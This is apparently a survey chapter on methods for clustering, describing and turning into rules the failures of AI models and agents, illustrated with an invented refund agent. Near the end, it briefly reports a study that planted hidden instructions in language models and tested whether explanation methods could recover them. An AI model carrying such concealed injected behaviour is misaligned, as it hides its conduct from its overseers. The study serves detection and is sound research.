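The result of one-by-one sorting can depend on the order of the failures, because the program never goes back to split or merge a type. The averages do not show this problem. If an early explanation leads to a broad type such as "wrong amount", most of the refund agent's later failures will fit it. Sorting the same failures in a few different orders would show whether the order affected the result.

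Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing traces, sorts failures in several rounds. In the typical procedure that Transluce documents, a language model reads each trace separately and notes what went wrong. A single further call then groups all the notes, for example by root cause, and more calls divide each group into smaller ones. In its guide to finding common failure modes, Transluce suggests continuing until each category is common in the data and specific enough for a developer to take a clear next step. These aims conflict, because each division makes a category more specific but less common.

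The call that receives all the notes resembles the single prompt that failed on 1,000 explanations. Current models handle long inputs much better than GPT-4o did, and the later rounds work on smaller sets, but a failure placed in the wrong category in the first round stays there. Docent makes the categories easier to check because it links each claim in its report to the runs behind it. It also stores the results of each step, so a developer can change how it groups the notes without paying to reread every trace.

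### Features that can overlap

Most of these methods put each failure in at most one group. That can be awkward, because an agent may skip the currency conversion and also forget to send a confirmation in the same run. ProbeAgent deals with this by recording each error in a run as a separate failure. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) uses features instead of groups, and several features can apply to the same item.

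BehaviorBox compares two language models to find kinds of text that one predicts better than the other. For each word in a large collection of text, it combines a 768-number embedding of the word in its context with the probability that each model gave the word. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each list of numbers from a few reusable patterns, called features. The autoencoder learns 3,000 features and uses an average of 50 for each word.

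Two probabilities among 770 numbers would hardly affect the result, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up until they make up 70% of the list's total magnitude. Like γ in Domino, this keeps the subject matter from outweighing the models' performance. For each feature, BehaviorBox collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly and keeps the feature only if the two models differ clearly on those words.

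The features can be very specific. One covers the word "were" after "if you", and another covers misspellings such as "wood" for "would" in historical texts. The features can also reveal differences that are not visible in an average. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model trained for conversation, predicted general text worse overall than its base model but did better on 17 of the 26 features that separated the two.

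BehaviorBox finds differences between models, so it would miss a weakness that both share. Its results also depend on settings such as the number of features and the weight of the probabilities. The lists of features were long enough that Tjuatja and Neubig grouped them again, partly by hand, to make them readable. For a developer who already has a list of failures, BehaviorBox is more useful for comparing two versions of a model than for replacing grouping.

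### How fine the groups should be

A short list of broad groups is easy to read but may hide important differences. Huang and colleagues compared ProbeAgent's groups with a fixed list of eight categories, using the same 961 failures. The category "incomplete" contained 264 of them, more than a quarter. ProbeAgent divided those 264 failures among 163 groups. In some of these failures, the agent had planned a step without carrying it out. In others, it had kept researching until the run ended without writing a file. Knowing which of these happened could help a developer fix the agent more than knowing only that its work was incomplete.

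The 163 groups average fewer than two failures each, though, so the list of groups is barely shorter than the original list. The full collection has the same problem. ProbeAgent sorted 1,244 failures into 565 groups, and for 536 of them it wrote a description that fitted the group and excluded similar failures. But 361 of the groups contain only one failure. A failure mode is defined as a recurring pattern, so these are still failure cases with a description attached.

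The other 204 groups are more realistic to read through, and they contain 883 failures, or 71% of the total. A developer who needs a shorter list could start with the 27 groups that include failures from more than one combination of model and supporting software, since these are less likely to reflect the quirks of a single agent. But a developer responsible for only one agent would care more about that agent's largest groups.

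Raising the margin μ splits the failures into more groups. When Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.02 to 0.05, the 1,244 failures formed 659 groups, three quarters of them containing a single failure, and the number of groups shared between agents fell from 27 to 13. Held-out agreement rose only from 88.5% to 89.3%, so their choice of the lower margin seems right. On the 961 failures, a margin of 0.20 left only 38 groups with more than one member.

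### Recognising a bad grouping

A group that is too broad often stands out by its size, like the one with 650 of 961 failures. Smaller groups that are too broad are harder to spot. In the pizza data, a person had separated wrong toppings from wrong variable names, but the language model merged them under "Entity Mislabeling", a name vague enough to fit both. One can check a group by drawing two of its failures at random and asking whether the same correction would have prevented both. If the refund agent has a "currency errors" group, a few draws will soon pair a wrong exchange rate with a missing conversion, which need different corrections.

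Groups of failures that share only a topic can pass tests that seem strict. Huang and colleagues showed annotators five of ProbeLLM's failures, four from one group and one from another, and asked them to find the intruder. The annotators succeeded 93.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that the groups are coherent, but a reader could often find the intruder by its subject alone. A harder test would take the intruder from the same topic, such as one answer that omits a currency conversion among four that use the wrong exchange rate. The group's name is another clue to whether its failures share more than a topic. If it names only a subject, like hyperfine splitting, it will also fit the questions on that subject that the model answered correctly, and its error ratio may be low.

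Splitting failures too finely leaves many of them on their own and produces many descriptions that differ only in a minor detail. One of ProbeAgent's groups contains four runs in which an agent kept researching and never created the required file, and its description applies only to JSON files. Yet Huang and colleagues point out that failing to export a CSV file and failing to export a JSON file can be the same error. If agents also fail to deliver CSV files because they keep researching, the file format in the description reflects the choice of tests more than the agents' behavior. A large number of groups from very few tasks is another warning sign. A single customer-service task from a banking benchmark led to 234 failures in 162 groups, although its long workflow may also leave room for many different mistakes.

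The refund shop's developers can nest the groups instead of choosing one level of detail for everyone. The group "uses a current value instead of the one from the day of purchase" could contain "applies today's exchange rate" and "refunds today's price". One sentence in the agent's instructions might fix both errors, but if they come from separate tools for looking up exchange rates and prices, each needs its own repair.

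## Describing a group of failures in words

Once a program has grouped the failures, developers need a sentence for each group that states what its failures have in common. A language model usually writes this sentence. Methods differ mainly in which cases they show the language model and how they check what it writes.

### What a contrast case adds

Suppose the invented refund shop's developers have a group of four failures. The agent refunded the wrong amount for a coat, a suitcase, a camera and a pair of boots, all bought in euros. The developers give the four cases to a language model and ask what they share. It outputs "fails on refunds". This is true of all four, but every request in the test set is for a refund, and the agent handled 800 of them correctly. The model did not have this information because the developers gave it only the failures.

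The developers then add a contrast case, which resembles the group's failures but which the agent handled correctly or got wrong for another reason. They choose a customer who returned the same coat after the same number of days but had paid in the shop's own currency. The agent refunded the right amount. The description "fails on refunds" now also covers a case the agent handled correctly, so the model has to find what sets the four failures apart. The only difference is the currency, so the model changes the description to "fails on refunds in a foreign currency".

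A contrast case works best when it is very similar to the failures. If the developers had chosen a pair of discounted socks that a customer returned the next day, the product, the price, the discount, the timing or the currency could have explained the difference.

Another close success can narrow the description further. If the agent gets a euro refund right for an item returned on the day of purchase, the failures seem to affect only later returns. For a same-day return, the current exchange rate is the correct one, so the developers can suspect that the agent always uses the current rate.

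Successes help to show when the agent fails, but a failure with a different cause can also serve as a contrast case and help to show what the agent does wrong. For example, the agent refunded the kettle, also bought in euros, without converting the price. A description that excludes the kettle has to name the mistake, such as "converts the price at today's exchange rate".

### Showing the model only failures

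The simplest method, which Stringham and colleagues call Direct, uses no contrast cases. It puts every question the target model got wrong into one prompt and asks GPT-4o what makes a failure more likely. The prompt asks for short descriptions that together cover as many failures as possible. It gives examples such as "requires addition with two-digit numbers", warns against vague words such as "complex", and allows the answer "None" if the failures have nothing distinctive in common.

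GPT-4o must also name features that separate wrong answers from right ones, although the prompt contains only questions with wrong answers. It therefore has to rely on its general knowledge of what such questions look like. This probably works better for school mathematics, which is common in training data, than for one shop's refund requests.

*ESPO* (2026), a system that improves the instructions given to a model, uses a similar method. A language model reads all the errors and names three to seven recurring patterns, each with a root cause, a list of the errors it covers and a suggested change to the instructions. In one example, it sorted 16 tweets whose sentiment a model had misjudged into five patterns. The two largest, with four tweets each, were opposite errors. The model rated factual sports reports as positive because of words like "wins", but rated rankings such as "top 5 teams"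 as neutral when they were positive. This step doesn't show the language model any tweets that were judged correctly, so a new instruction based on four errors could easily cause mistakes on those.

### Comparing failures with successes

*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced D5, a method for finding differences between any two collections of texts. Developers can use it to describe failures by comparing the inputs the target model got wrong with those it got right.

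D5 first proposes descriptions and then checks them. For the proposals, a language model receives a few random texts from each collection, along with a sentence stating what the user wants to learn. D5 repeats this with different samples until it has 60 candidate descriptions. A second model then reads the texts one at a time and judges whether each candidate is true of them. The result is a score that Zhong and colleagues call validity:

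validity(h) = average of T(h, x) over the failures − average of T(h, x) over the successes

Here h is the description, x is one text, and T(h, x) is the judge's certainty, from 0 to 1, that h is true of x. D5 discards candidates whose difference could plausibly be due to chance.

If every judgment is yes or no, the first average is the description's coverage, and the second is the share of successes that fit it. In the refund example, "involves a foreign currency" fits 60 of the 200 failures and 20 of the 800 successes, so its validity is 0.30 − 0.025 = 0.275. "Complex request" fits 160 failures and 540 successes, so its validity is 0.80 − 0.675 = 0.125. "Any refund request" scores 0, and a description that fits only a single failure scores 0.005. Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow therefore score low.

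Checking the proposed descriptions improved the results. Zhong and colleagues built 300 artificial problems with known answers and had GPT-4 propose the descriptions. D5 matched the known answer 8% of the time when it picked a proposal at random, and 27% of the time when it picked the one with the highest validity. Without the user's goal, the 27% fell to 15%. The problems included a distracting difference, such as one collection being in English and the other in French when the user had asked about topics. Real failures can contain similar distractions, so it helps to tell the model what kind of pattern would be useful.

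Even 27% is low, although much of that may be due to the models of the time. The model's validity scores can also be too high. For each of five findings that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail, the model's score was higher than the one they calculated from crowdworkers' judgments. One of these D5 findings was that an informal tone was more common in one set of examples where two models gave different answers about whether one sentence follows from another. Its validity was 0.24 according to the scoring model and 0.08 according to the crowdworkers' judgments. Some of the gap may arise because the model scored texts from the half of the data used to generate the descriptions, while the crowdworkers judged texts from the other half.

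### Refining a description with counterexamples

In an earlier experiment, the researchers who developed IntegrAI asked people to describe regions of data where an AI model did especially well or badly. Only half of the participants described the regions accurately, and those who did later performed better with the model's help. Because of this result, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the descriptions in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*.

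IntegrAI first looks for regions of an embedding space where people should change how much they rely on the model. Each region is a neighbourhood around a central point. A language model then describes the examples inside one region. IntegrAI searches the embeddings for counterexamples, such as examples outside the region that resemble the description, and the language model revises the description to account for them.

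In an invented example, a region contains coats and boots bought in euros, and the first description is "refunds for clothing". The search finds a shirt bought in the shop's own currency, which fits the description but is outside the region. It also finds a camera bought in euros, which is inside the region but doesn't fit the description. The revised description is "purchases in euros".

This procedure compares examples inside a region with examples outside it, rather than failures with successes. When Stringham and colleagues tested IntegrAI, their settings required only about a third of the examples in a region to be failures. The resulting description can therefore be accurate for the region without distinguishing its failures from its successes.

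### Choosing the closest contrast cases

In ProbeLLM, the search program for single questions, Huang and colleagues take a few failures (for example, three) near the centre of each cluster and a few near the edge. They pair each edge failure with a contrast case, the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. A language model reads all of these and writes the cluster's description.

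Each kind of evidence helps prevent a different error. Without the central failures, the description may be vague or inconsistent. Without the edge failures, it may be too broad, and without the successes, the language model can't identify what separates a failure from a correct answer. Huang and colleagues present this as the intuition behind the method rather than as an experimental result. The search probably helps supply the successes, since its Micro mode creates many slight variations of a question and the target model answers some of them correctly.

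One of the resulting descriptions concerns calculations on 32-bit numbers. A small error in one step, such as rotating the digits one place too far, makes all the later steps wrong, and the target model's check of its answer then contradicts its calculation. This description gives a developer much more information than "fails at binary arithmetic". For clusters below a certain size, however, ProbeLLM shows the language model all the failures and no successes. Contrast cases may matter most for small clusters, because a handful of failures can easily share a detail by accident.

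In ProbeAgent, a language model writes a description of each group of failures, then checks it against every failure in the group and the 15 most similar failures outside it. The description must fit every failure in the group and none of the other 15. If it doesn't, ProbeAgent marks the group as unresolved, which happened to 29 of the 565 groups.

The rule favours descriptions that name a specific mistake. In one group of eight failures, the agent transferred a customer to a human employee, treated the task as finished and skipped the required closing steps. An agent that had completed those steps would not fit this description, so few successes are likely to match it. But neither the description nor ProbeAgent's test, which contains no successes, shows how often an agent completes the steps after such a transfer.

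The test is also easier to pass than it looks, for two reasons. The model compares the description with its own explanation of each failure, so a wrong explanation can lead to a wrong description that passes. And most of the groups contain a single failure, so each of those descriptions has to fit only one failure.

### A test with known answers

Stringham and colleagues tested whether several methods could recover known failure patterns. They used MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems labelled by skill, and the mathematics and health questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with subject labels. Every skill or subject on which a model's error ratio was at least 0.5 counted as a known pattern. The methods received the questions without the labels.

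An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated how well each description matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect match. The researchers averaged the best match scores over the known patterns. For the skill of multiplying and dividing fractions, a description that mentioned multiplication or division with "a mix of fractions and whole numbers" scored 4. One about "sequential operations on fractions" scored 3, and one about adding and subtracting fractions scored 2. The researchers consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough to teach from, while one that scores 3 often leaves out something important and can mislead.

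The table shows the scores when the methods were given only the questions. Mapper Graphs groups the questions by their embeddings and then uses the Direct prompt on each group.

| Model that made the errors | Questions | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
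| Claude 3 Sonnet | MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Direct did best overall, with several scores close to 4 and an average of about 3.6, compared with 3.0 for D5 and 2.9 for IntegrAI. But Mapper Graphs did clearly better than Direct on the errors of Claude 3 Sonnet and slightly better on MMLU mathematics.

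Recovering a single pattern was no easier than recovering several. For GPT-4o, which had only one known pattern, Direct scored 3.00. Most of the failures in the prompt were unrelated to this pattern, which may explain the result.

The researchers then repeated the test with the reasoning that the target models had written before their answers. The results were mixed, even though this reasoning often contains the mistake. Direct improved on three of the seven sets of errors and got worse on four. On Opus's errors, it fell from 3.92 to 3.00, while IntegrAI reached its highest score, 3.25. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to concern a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of a mathematical concept. Correct written solutions to mathematics problems also nearly always have several steps, so "requires multi-step reasoning" fits many successes too.

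The models that made the errors date from 2023 and 2024, as does GPT-4o, which wrote the descriptions for every method. Current models may well write better descriptions, and the ranking of the methods could change. The researchers averaged three runs of the judge, which shows how much the judge varies but not how much the descriptions would vary if GPT-4o wrote them again, so the scores are less certain than they look.

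### Checks by people and by models

Huang and colleagues had two annotators check ProbeAgent's descriptions of failure groups. They drew 30 failures that ProbeAgent had not used to form the groups or write the descriptions, but had later assigned to a group. They paired each failure once with its own group's description and once with a similar group's. The annotators saw the task, the relevant parts of the trace and one description at a time, without knowing which kind it was. One annotator accepted 28 of the 30 assigned descriptions and the other accepted 26, an average of 90.0%. Each rejected 25 of the 30 similar ones, or 83.3%.

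The rejection rate is the stricter test, because a vague description is easy to accept. With only 30 failures, the true rate could be from about 66% to 93%. In the remaining cases, the annotators either accepted the similar description or found too little evidence to decide. Some of those descriptions may have fit the failures, since ProbeAgent often splits one kind of mistake into several groups.

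The annotators who reviewed ProbeLLM rated its descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the failures, 4.37 for specificity and 4.47 for usefulness in diagnosis. They saw failures from the group but no successes, so they could rate a description highly even if it also fitted many questions the target model had answered correctly.

Most other figures on the quality of descriptions come from model judges. For example, ProbeAgent's held-out agreement of 88.5% depends entirely on GPT-5.6-sol, the same model that wrote the descriptions. In the test by Stringham and colleagues, one person also scored the matches, and their scores differed from o3-mini's by only 0.051 on average. This strongly supports o3-mini as a judge, but the comparison covered only Direct. People do so little of the checking partly because it is expensive. Zhong and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to check 21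 descriptions on fewer than 200 texts each.

### Simple prompts or embeddings with contrast

A simple prompt did best in the only test with known patterns, and *ESPO* still relies on one. ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent, also from 2026, instead group failures by their embeddings and use contrast cases. Nobody appears to have compared these newer systems with Direct on the same failures, so it is unclear which approach works better.

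The existing test does not settle the matter, because its known patterns are topics (school skills and subjects), which a model can often recognise from the questions alone. ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent look for shared mistakes instead. A description of a mistake, such as "converts the price at today's exchange rate", would score badly against the label "currency conversion", even though the description is more useful to a developer.

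The test also provides little evidence about the value of close contrast cases. D5 did worse than Direct despite using successes, but it chose those successes at random. Zhong and colleagues also note that D5 sometimes repeats a finding in different words, for example reporting both "rude and unprofessional" and "rude and unhelpful" airline staff. This lowers the score when a method may give only as many descriptions as there are known patterns. Direct can avoid repetition more easily because it writes all its descriptions in one answer.

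The effect of grouping is somewhat clearer, because Mapper Graphs and Direct use much the same prompt. On the six sets of errors where both have a score, Mapper Graphs averaged 3.2 and Direct 3.7, so grouping by embedding did not help overall. Grouping may help more with larger collections, since Chirkova and colleagues found that GPT-4o could no longer sort 1,000 explanations in a single prompt.

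A fair comparison would use failures with known mistakes, give every method the same language model, and test grouping and contrast cases separately. Until someone runs one, developers with a few hundred failures can reasonably start with a simple prompt and add the most similar success for a few of the failures. Adding these takes little effort and should help, for the reason shown in the refund example.

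### Signs of a bad description

Some bad descriptions are easy to recognise without running tests. A description that uses words such as "complex", "advanced" or "multi-step" usually fits many successes too. IntegrAI produced one about "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which still scored 3 as a match for abstract algebra. A reader can ask what a simple or single-step case would look like and whether the model gets such cases right.

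A description may also combine several mistakes. ProbeLLM's group of database errors includes designs that store an author's name twice, and its description also covers rules that refer to other tables in a way standard database software does not allow. One correction would not prevent both mistakes, so the group should probably be split.

Other descriptions go beyond the evidence. The database description adds that the root cause "appears to be pattern-matching against common schema templates", but the language model that wrote this had seen only questions and answers. Those can show what the target model got wrong, but not what happened inside it. Developers should delete such guesses or label them as hypotheses to test.

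A description can also repeat the checker's verdict instead of explaining it. "Refunds the wrong amount" fits all four of the shop's euro failures, but the checker had already reported that. One of ProbeAgent's descriptions, which covers 11 failures, begins with "The checker rejects the submission" and then gives the cause as files left outside the permitted area. This identifies a mistake, but developers should check that the instructions mentioned the restriction, since otherwise the fault lies in the test.

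A description is too vague if people can't agree on what it covers. To check, two developers can independently mark which of the same ten new requests fit the description. If they disagree on several, the description needs rewriting before anyone measures how often the agent fails on the cases it covers.

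## Writing a failure as a rule or a program

Two developers who disagree about which requests a sentence covers can settle the matter by rewriting it as a rule, a condition that a program can check. In the invented refund shop, "fails on refunds in a foreign currency" becomes:

IF purchase currency ≠ shop currency THEN expect a failure

A program can apply this rule to any request and will give the same answer every time. Language models are less consistent when they apply rules written in prose. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) examines how models follow coding rules of this kind, and every genuine deviation it reports involved a rule that did not state which inputs it applied to. One rule concerned invalid input, and a model that wrote the same function several times treated 0 as invalid in some versions and valid in others.

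Because a rule's matches are exact, developers can count them. A rule's precision is the share of matching cases that are failures. With w wrong answers and r right answers among the matches,

precision = w / (w + r)

Precision carries the same information as the error ratio but is easier to read. An error ratio of 3 is a precision of 75%.

### Precision against coverage

In the refund shop, the foreign-currency rule matches 80 tests, and 60 of them are failures. Suppose the developers add a second condition, that the refund is partial. The rule now matches 50 tests, and 48 of them are failures.

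| Rule (invented refund agent) | Tests that match | Failures | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency | 80 | 60 | 75% | 30% |
| Foreign currency and partial refund | 50 | 48 | 96% | 24% |
| Foreign currency and full refund | 30 | 12 | 40% | 6% |

The narrower rule does not explain the 12 failures in the last row, which covers 30 tests. That failure rate of 40% is still twice the agent's overall rate of 20%, so full refunds in a foreign currency are not safe either. The 12 failures may have a different cause from the other 48.

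Developers looking for the cause will probably prefer the narrower rule. Nearly every request that fits it fails, so they can easily reproduce the error and quickly check whether a repair works. They should keep the 12 other failures as a separate group and rerun all 80 tests after the repair.

The shop's staff only need to know which requests to take over, so the wider rule may suit them better. With the narrower rule, they handle 50 requests and prevent up to 48 errors. The wider rule gives them 30 more requests and prevents up to 12 more errors, or one for every 2.5 extra requests. The extra work is worthwhile if a wrong refund costs the shop more than 2.5 times as much as handling a request by hand.

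Adding a condition to a rule never increases the number of requests that match. It usually raises precision, because the developers or a program chose the condition for that purpose, but part of the rise may be luck. If 48 of 50 tests fail, the true failure rate could be from about 87% to 99%. A program that tries hundreds of conditions will also find some that look good by chance, so the developers need to test the rule on new requests.

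### Generating scenes for a car detector

New cases are easy to obtain if a program generates them. In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019), Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues used generated images to find and test rules for SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in images. They described the scenes in Scenic, a programming language that leaves chosen details to chance, and rendered them with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For example, a Scenic program can place a car somewhere on a visible traffic island, facing up to 90 degrees to either side. Each run picks an exact position and angle.

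Every scene therefore comes with a list of named features, which are much easier to write rules about than pixels. They include the time of day, 14 kinds of weather, and the model, colour, heading and position of each car. The researchers calculated a few more, such as the distance from the camera to the other car.

They wrote four scenarios. In the first, a car sticks out from a traffic island 5 to 20 metres from the camera. For each scenario, they generated 950 scenes to learn rules from and another 950 to test them. They scored the detector's output on each scene with the F1 score:

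F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of cars the detector found, FP the number of misplaced or duplicate boxes, and FN the number of cars it missed. A scene counted as correct if the score was above 0.8. This threshold is strict, because in a scene with one car, a single extra box lowers the score to 0.67 even if the detector found the car.

A rule learner then searched for conditions on the features that separated the correct scenes from the incorrect ones. The researchers wrote these conditions back into the Scenic program, so that it generated only scenes that fit the rule. For the first scenario, the best failure rule was:

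x coordinate ≤ −200.76 AND distance ≤ 8.84 m AND car model = Pranger

The detector failed on 34.7% of the original scenes and on 87.2% of 500 new scenes that fit this rule. The best success rule had a single condition, an x coordinate of at least −198.1, and raised the share of correct scenes from 65.3% to 89.4% on the test set. At that spot on the game's map, this condition means the other car is more than 11 metres away. Surprisingly, the detector did worse when the other car was close.

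| Scenario | Correct: all scenes → success rule | Incorrect: all scenes → failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a traffic island | 65.3% → 89.4% | 34.7% → 87.2% |
| One car partly hidden behind another | 72.3% → 82.3% | 27.7% → 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in the sun's glare | 61.7% → 79.4% | 38.3% → 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 89.6% → 96.2% | 10.4% → 57.3% |

Most of these increases are far too large to be due to chance, but the table makes the methods look somewhat better than they are. Kim and colleagues tried four methods and report the best one for each scenario. They chose it using the same scenes that supply the final figures. Some of the other rules were useless. In the fourth scenario, one method's rule produced failures in only 9.9% of the new scenes, slightly fewer than with no rule.

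The failure rules also have low coverage, which was zero on some test sets. If the program picks among 14 car models at random, a Pranger appears in only about 7% of scenes, so the first scenario's rule can account for at most about a fifth of the failures. The paper gives this rule's share of the "feature space" as 69.2%, but this cannot mean 69.2% of scenes, because the detector would then have failed on at least 60% of all scenes. The fourth scenario's rule is even narrower, because it requires a particular model for each of three cars, a combination found in roughly one in 2,700 scenes, and also restricts the colours of two of them. A developer could use it to produce failures for debugging, but it would predict almost none of the failures in ordinary scenes.

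### Decision trees and anchors

Kim and colleagues used two kinds of rule learner, each with and without information about the detector's internal activity. The first, a decision tree, divides the whole collection with a series of yes-or-no questions, chosen to best separate failures from successes. For the refund agent, a tree might first split the requests by whether the purchase was in a foreign currency, then split the foreign-currency requests by whether the refund is partial. Each path through the tree is a rule. Two paths give the last two rows of the refund table, and the third covers the 920 requests in the shop's own currency, on which the agent fails 15% of the time.

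The second kind starts from a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that nearly guarantees a model's output, whatever the values of the other features. Let x be the case, f(x) the output, and A a set of conditions, with A(x) = 1 if x meets all of them. Let D be a distribution of varied cases. Then A is an anchor for x if

A(x) = 1 and P[f(z) = f(x)] ≥ τ, for z drawn from D(z | A)

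A set of conditions is an anchor for a case x if x meets them and a random case z that also meets them produces the same output with a probability of at least τ, which the researchers set to 0.95. In one of their examples, "not" and "bad" together were an anchor for a program that judged the tone of film reviews. If both words appeared, the program almost always rated the text as positive. To get failure rules, Kim and colleagues replaced the output with the label "correct" or "incorrect".

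Several anchors may fit the same case, so the search looks for the most general one:

maximise P[A(z) = 1], for z drawn from D, subject to precision(A) ≥ τ

The share being maximised counts all matching cases, whether the model gets them right or wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues call it coverage too, although it is not a share of the errors. The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, keeping the ten most promising sets of conditions at each step. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it accepts an anchor once the samples give enough confidence that the true precision is at least τ.

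For a failed partial refund in euros, the rule "foreign currency" is not an anchor at a precision threshold of 95%, because its precision is only 75%. Adding "partial refund" raises the precision to 96%, but the search would sample more than 50 requests before accepting the combined rule.

Anchors produced the best failure rules in three of the four car scenarios. Trees described successes better, which were more common and covered a wider range of scenes. This fits how the methods work, since an anchor only has to be accurate near one case, while a tree has to divide the whole collection.

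The weakness of anchors is that the search always returns a rule, even if it matches only the original case, which Ribeiro and colleagues point out is still a valid anchor. *ReasonX* (2026), which takes its rules from a decision tree, returns no rule if the tree is not confident enough about a case. In its comparison, requiring more confidence made anchors less general, and the tree's rules had higher precision and applied to more cases on average. A developer who wants one list of rules for all failures should probably begin with a tree, then use anchors to investigate the failures it leaves unexplained.

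### Rules that expose a faulty test

An expert can also read a rule and recognise that the failures it describes come from invalid tests. Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, learned rules from tests of an aircraft autopilot that had to reach a given altitude within 500 seconds. One rule predicted failure whenever the nose pointed down and the throttle stayed near zero for the first 300 seconds. The aircraft's handbook states that to climb, a pilot must apply enough throttle and keep the nose from pointing down, so the tests were invalid and the autopilot was not at fault.

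On average, the rules from their best method covered 88% of failures with a precision of 72%. These are good figures for systems whose inputs are all numbers or fixed options. To write such rules for a chatbot, someone first has to describe each request using numbers or fixed options.

### Programs learned from examples

Inductive synthesis searches for a whole program that reproduces a set of examples. In *Why did you do that?*, Paçacı, Johnson and colleagues (2019) applied it to a small neural network that decided whether a car should stop or go at a traffic light. They varied the distance to the light in one-metre steps and kept as examples the endpoints and the points where the network's decision changed. A synthesiser then searched for a logic program consistent with all of them. For a red light it found, in effect, "if the distance is less than 60 metres, stop; otherwise go".

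The synthesiser looks for a program that fits the examples exactly, so it works badly with noisy data. One wrong verdict from a checker could mean it finds no suitable program, or only a very convoluted one. Paçacı and colleagues trained the network on data with 2% wrong labels and took the synthesiser's examples from the network's answers, which were cleaner than the labels. Even then, the full problem was too large for the synthesiser, so they kept only the four examples with a red light. Their English translation of the program swaps "stop" and "go". Running the program on the four examples reveals the mistake, so it is useful to keep the program alongside the sentence.

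Language models can now do this on a larger scale. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses one to write programs that reproduce the behaviour of industrial controllers from records of their inputs and outputs. The programs agreed with the controllers on 94.1% of the steps in new records, compared with 39.7% for an older method that builds automata, which are networks of states and transitions. On the records used for learning, the older method had scored 97.0%, slightly more than the language model, so a good fit to known cases is poor evidence that a rule will work on new ones.

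Most of the remaining errors in *Trace2ST* involved behaviour that did not appear in the original records. For 31 programs, the researchers added one more round of test inputs, and average agreement on unseen inputs rose from 80.3% to 98.4%. The refund shop's developers could do the same by generating requests that their rule has not covered, such as full refunds in currencies missing from the first tests.

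### Rules written by language models

A language model can also write rules directly from failures. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RIMRULE*, give a model the trace of a failed run and the trace of a correct one, and ask for an if-then rule that would have prevented the mistake. They keep the rule only if it improves the agent's result on the same task. Their program then removes or generalises rules to reduce this cost:

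cost = α × (total length of the rules) − [k log(k/n) + (n − k) log(1 − k/n)]

Here n is the number of failures, k is the number that the rules correct, and α sets the penalty for length. The program therefore drops a rule if the saving in length outweighs the loss of corrected failures. Oddly, the second part of the formula is small both when the rules correct nearly all the failures and when they correct nearly none. The formula works only because the search starts from rules that already correct many failures.

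On ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that require several tools, the program cut 72 rules to 67, and the small model Llama 3.2's accuracy rose from 26.5% without rules to 31.1% with the final set. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right function, it cut 151 rules to 121, and accuracy rose from 50.1% to 56.6%. The ToolHop result is weaker than it looks because the gain amounts to about three of the test's 70 questions. Accuracy also rose on tools absent from the training tasks.

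Many of the rules helped other models. Those learned from Llama 3.2 raised the accuracy of o1-mini, a stronger model, from 53.2% to 57.4% on ToolHop, although GPT-4o's fell slightly. But these rules are instructions in an agent's prompt, and the agent has to judge whether each one applies, so developers cannot count exact matches as they can for the foreign-currency rule.

Language models can instead supply the features, and a conventional learner can find the rules. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) tested this by giving five language models hidden instructions, so the correct rules were known. One instruction was to write long explanations of topics that are uncommon but viewed positively. Each model also scored thousands of topics from 1 to 5 on 11 features, including familiarity and controversy. Sovrano then used several learners to try to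 recover the conditions in the instructions from the scores and the explanations.

Decision trees recovered none of the conditions exactly. RuleFit, an established method that selects rules from many small trees, ranked the exact rule first in 31.4% of cases on average, and Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, did so in 57.1%. But a rule with a slightly different threshold can match nearly the same topics, and the two methods' top rules did about equally well at identifying the topics that had actually triggered the behaviour. The length of RuleSHAP's output is a bigger problem for a reader, because it returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model.

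Language models can also write test generators. *ScenicRules* (2026) uses language models to turn descriptions of real collisions into Scenic programs. Most of the programs follow Scenic's structure and syntax, but small errors remain, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviours. A developer should look at a few of the generated scenes before trusting a failure rate measured on such scenes.

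### Missing and misleading features

A rule can only use features that someone has named. In the second car scenario, the game added pedestrians that the Scenic program did not specify, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game provided no data on pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect this is why anchors did poorly in that scenario.

A rule's author can overlook a relevant attribute, even one that has already been named. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), a language model turned health insurance policies into rules. In 73.5% of the errors, a rule applied but was wrong, usually because the model had left out a relevant attribute. The model often did this when the list of attributes was long.

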